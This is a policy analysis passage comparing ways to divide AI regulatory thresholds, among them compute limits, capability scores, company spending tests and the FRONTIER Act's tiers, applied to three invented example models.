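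If capability scores replaced training compute, a model with a mistakenly low score would still escape every rule tied to the threshold. An organization would also have to choose the tests and keep them up to date, which compute does not require. Adding new tests changes the estimated difficulty of the old ones, which changes the scores of models already on the market. A single update could move many models across a threshold in a day, much as the credit-rating agencies downgraded thousands of securities at once in 2008. Developers would also have a reason to lobby the organization, or to favor a rival index that gave their models lower scores.

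Researchers can also raise a model's capability score and bring it under the rules if they discover that it is more capable than they thought, which they can't do with a compute total. But they need a reason to re-evaluate the model, such as an incident report, and its developer would not have to file a report if that duty depended on the same score that underrated the model.

A more accurate score therefore makes the rules less likely to fail together, but it doesn't make such a failure less severe. It may also encourage legislators to attach more duties to the score, as regulators did with credit ratings while those still worked reasonably well. A capability score works best for duties that begin once a model exists, such as safeguards at release. Protection against theft has to start earlier, and incident reporting should not depend on the score at all.

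## Proposals for dividing the AI threshold

A better score would still leave every duty depending on one number. Other proposals would split the duties among several thresholds, or give the law more than one way to cover a dangerous model. There are six main designs, and legislators could combine most of them:

- a separate number for each duty;
- two stages, in which compute decides which models need an evaluation and the evaluation decides what else applies;
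- rules for companies, based on their revenue or research spending;
- several alternative criteria, any one of which is enough;
- a line that moves by formula or by a regulator's decision; and
- designation of individual models.

### Three models for comparing the designs

Suppose a law has four duties, all starting at 10^26 training operations: reporting incidents, protecting the model against theft, testing it before release, and paying for a yearly outside audit. Three invented companies each train a general-purpose model:

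- A startup distils a rival's model, using 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The new model matches the best ones at breaking into computer systems. The startup has spent $20 million on AI in three years.
- A telephone company uses 2 × 10^26 operations, but its model turns out far weaker than the leading ones. The company earns $20 billion a year and has spent $400 million on AI in three years.
- A leading AI company uses better algorithms to train one of the world's most capable models with only 8 × 10^25 operations. It has spent $20 billion on AI in three years.

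The single line puts all four duties on the telephone company's model and none on the other two, which are the dangerous ones.

### Separate numbers and two-stage tests

The simplest change is to keep training compute as the measure but give each duty its own threshold. For example, incident reporting could start at 10^24 operations, theft protection and testing at 10^25, and audits at 10^26. The Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI already sets different compute thresholds for requiring notice of an investment and for banning it.

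Bommasani and colleagues go further in their report for California and recommend choosing each threshold to suit the purpose of the policy. A rule meant to spare startups could use revenue or the number of employees. A rule against misuse could use tests for dangerous abilities, and a rule about widespread disruption could use the number of people who rely on a model. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praise an earlier version of the report, in comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, for recognizing that different AI policies need different criteria.

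A low threshold suits incident reports because a developer incurs reporting costs only when something goes wrong. The government's costs could still be large. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They recommend starting with a short list of reportable events and revising it as reports come in. A legislature could then cover many developers without overwhelming the regulator.

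Separate thresholds help less if compute itself is the wrong measure. As algorithms improve, equally capable models need less compute to train, so they can fall below one threshold after another until their developers only have to report incidents. Legislators would also have to justify three thresholds, and they already struggle to justify one.

A two-stage rule uses compute only to decide which models must be examined. The telephone company would have to test its model but would have few further obligations if the result was weak.

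California and Congress have both considered versions of this design. In 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended SB 53 to make developers set capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one, and record what they did about it. The FRONTIER Act would make a large developer state its risk thresholds and assess each frontier model against them. In both cases the developer writes the second test, although the federal bill would let a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements.

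An independent test would be more reliable, but someone has to run it. Bommasani and colleagues ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough for this purpose. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Even with good evaluators, nobody would have to test a model below the first threshold, which would include the startup's model if the filter is set at 10^25.

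### Covering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers regardless of which models they train. Coverage could depend on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing power. The paper compares this approach with finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly and American law often regulates the firm that sells them.

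They argue in part that danger increasingly comes from whole systems. A company may combine several models with other software and let them compute for a long time. Three models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would all fall below a threshold of 10^26, although together they took 1.8 × 10^26. Some dangers also have little to do with the properties of any one model, such as an employee leaking a secret training method or sabotaging the company's safety systems.

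Ball and Ramakrishnan also use OpenAI's smaller models as evidence against the compute threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the earlier, full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, but it was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the law covered OpenAI as a company, nobody would need to know o3-mini's exact training compute to decide whether OpenAI had duties.

The main objection to company-based thresholds is that a small company can train a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues give DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a very influential model. They advise against generic company measures, which could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test avoids covering those companies because it ignores their ordinary business, but it would still miss a startup that trains a dangerous model.

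A compute threshold can miss the same developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an analysis of SB 53, notes that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26 operations. US government testers had found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and to jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to ignore its restrictions.

How much these omissions matter depends on the law's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task for now is to help the public and government understand new risks, and they count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. *Trust but Verify* also describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and it lists which companies to cover among the first questions California must settle. A law that covers the leading companies can provide much of this evidence, since new abilities usually appear there first. Such a law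 does less to prevent harm, because a startup's copy of last year's best model could do the same damage as the original.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines a company test with the compute threshold. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each tier includes all the duties of the tiers below it. The spending and revenue figures cover the previous three years and include affiliates.

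| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Report on each new or substantially changed model; incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

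The auditor of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own framework, while the licensed organization judges whether, given that framework and the company's other precautions, the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. Only the richest developers would have to pay for the licensed organization's more demanding check. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators.

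The tiers work well in the telephone company's case. Its $400 million in AI spending keeps it in the lowest tier, so it has to write a report on its model and disclose serious incidents but doesn't need a framework or an audit.

But every tier depends on the 10^26 line, so the startup has no duties. The leading AI company is in the top tier if it has ever trained a model above the line, but the U.S. House bill requires the company's framework to cover only models above 10^26, so the company could leave its efficient model out. If it had never started a run above the line, none of the duties would apply, even if it spent $20 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover the company in both cases.

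The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the licensed organization concludes that a model poses such a risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours. The Secretary's power also applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against the efficient model.

The two higher tiers cover only companies with both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that spent $15 billion of investors' money but earned only $2 billion in three years would fall outside the top tier. The $50 million revenue test for the middle tier is much easier to meet.

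### Alternative criteria, moving lines and named models

A law can avoid that gap by applying when any one of its criteria is met, as the American bank categories do. An AI law might cover a model if its training compute, its score on a test of dangerous abilities or its number of users is high enough. Bommasani and colleagues point to the criteria that the European Commission weighs when it designates a model, which include energy use and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

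If three criteria each miss 30% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, all three miss the same dangerous model only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if each also wrongly covers 5% of harmless models, together they cover about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). The design therefore misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones, and these false alarms will cost more if the duties include an expensive audit. The four duties still start together, so a model that all three criteria miss is subject to none of them.

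A moving threshold keeps a single criterion but updates its number over time. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, and predicts that a fixed threshold will need repeated updates. A legislature could write the adjustment into law, but the result would depend heavily on the rate it chose. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be about 2.1 × 10^25 if it halved every 16 months, and about 3.7 × 10^24 if it fell to a third of its value each year.

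Legislators could instead let a regulator decide. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, but only to consider raising the numbers. A new California bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that AI companies can use for their own research. Mowshowitz says the government would decide how those limits change over time.

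Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updates can fix a compute threshold, since a new number does not make compute a better indicator of danger. Bommasani and colleagues want the law to provide a way to replace the metric as well as the number.

Designating models individually avoids the search for a formula. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, and the American government has acted against individual models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules and commitments, reports that an export-control directive of June 12, 2026, blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for people who were not US citizens. But a regulator has to learn about each model and then make a separate decision on it, which becomes slow if many small companies distil capable models.

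### The three models under each design

The table applies one version of each design to the three invented models. Other versions would give different results, but the ones shown use thresholds close to those already in laws or bills.

| Design and version | Startup's distilled model (2.2 × 10^24) | Telephone company's weak model (2 × 10^26) | AI company's efficient model (8 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
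| Single line at 10^26 | None | All four duties | None |
| Separate numbers: incident reports from 10^24, theft protection and testing from 10^25, audits from 10^26 | Incident reports | All four | All except the audit |
| Two stages: testing and temporary theft protection from 10^25, with the results deciding the rest | None | Testing, and theft protection until the results | All four |
| Company test: $1 billion in AI spending over three years | None | None | All four |
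| Alternatives: 10^26, or a high score on a test of dangerous abilities | All four, if somebody tests it | All four | All four, if somebody tests it |
| Moving line: lowered from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 | None | All four | All four |
| Designation, with a line at 10^26 | All four, once designated | All four | All four, once designated |

The efficient model is fairly easy to cover. A company test covers it without any estimate of the model's compute or capability, and a lower threshold also works for now. The weak model is harmless under every design, so the designs differ only in how much money its owner wastes. The owner wastes the least under the two-stage design and the company test.

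The startup's model is hard for these proposals to cover. Alternative criteria and designation apply to it only if somebody tests it or otherwise learns what it can do. Under separate thresholds, the startup would at least have to report incidents, but only after something has gone wrong.

Lowering the two-stage filter to 10^24 would classify all three models correctly. The startup would have to test its model, and the other duties would apply once the test showed that it was dangerous. But by Heim and Koessler's rough prices, the chips for a 10^24 run cost only about $700,000. A $100,000 test would add 14% to that, and many of the companies paying for it would have harmless models. Better distillation could also put the startup's next model below 10^24.

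Combining a company test with a low threshold for incident reports would be cheaper. The leading AI company would have all four duties, and the other two companies would only have to report incidents. The startup could still release its model untested, but a report of the first break-in would give the regulator a reason to examine and designate the startup.

### What a divided threshold costs

Using several compute thresholds requires little extra measurement, because a developer can compare the same total with each. Tests based on the company itself and alternative criteria require more. The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts money for developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, so a company that uses the same chips to train models and to serve customers would have to split the chips' cost between the two uses. A threshold based on the number of users is even harder to apply to open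 models, because their developers may not know how many people use them.

More thresholds also mean more disputes about how to count compute. Suppose a training run fails after 3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer starts again and finishes with another 8 × 10^25. The total is either 8 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26, depending on whether the failed run counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this among several unsettled questions, including how to count the compute of a model that keeps learning after release and whether a new model should be covered because an older, covered one invented its design. With a threshold at each power of ten, the answers would affect more models.

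Developers would have more thresholds to stay just below, although each one that shrank its training run would escape fewer duties. Under a spending test, a company just below $1 billion in spending might instead postpone security work, because the FRONTIER Act counts that spending toward the threshold too. Companies far above the threshold would have little reason to do this.

Developers have the least certainty before training under designs that rely on test results. Under a two-stage rule, a developer would know that it had to pay for a test but not whether an audit would follow. A threshold that changes over time also causes uncertainty, since it could fall during a long training run. A legislature could prevent this by applying the threshold in force when training began. The FRONTIER Act offers partial protection by delaying any new threshold for at least 180 days after publication.

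Citing experience with an earlier AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that few companies may visibly comply if they decide for themselves whether they are covered. Outsiders can repeat a capability test, but a regulator would need access to a developer's accounts to check its spending.

### Duties that could still start together

Duties that work only in combination are the best candidates for a shared threshold. CSIS found four such duties in all nine of the frameworks it compared: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks and reducing them. These duties, and any audit of the safety framework, could reasonably share a threshold. It would preferably be based on the company's AI spending, because a safety framework describes how a company works.

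That framework should then cover any of the company's general-purpose models that might be dangerous, including those below 10^26. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed foundation models below the compute threshold from SB 53 in response to opposition. Restoring them for large developers alone would cover the efficient model without adding duties for startups.

Incident reporting should have a separate, much lower threshold because it backs up the other duties. Other duties that take little work, such as notifying the regulator of a new model, could share this threshold. Bommasani and colleagues also propose voluntary reports from users alongside compulsory ones from developers. User reports need no threshold, so they could alert a regulator to a dangerous model that no threshold covered.

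Protection against model theft has to be in place before test results are available, so the threshold for requiring it must be based on planned compute or company spending. For large companies, the requirement could take effect at the same time as the framework duties. A smaller company planning an unusually large training run would need a separate compute threshold, since its spending might not reach the company threshold until after it had trained the model.

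Emergency powers don't need a size threshold, because an order to suspend a model requires evidence that the specific model is dangerous, and the order doesn't burden other developers. If the FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary restrict any general-purpose model on such evidence, the power would also cover the startup's model.
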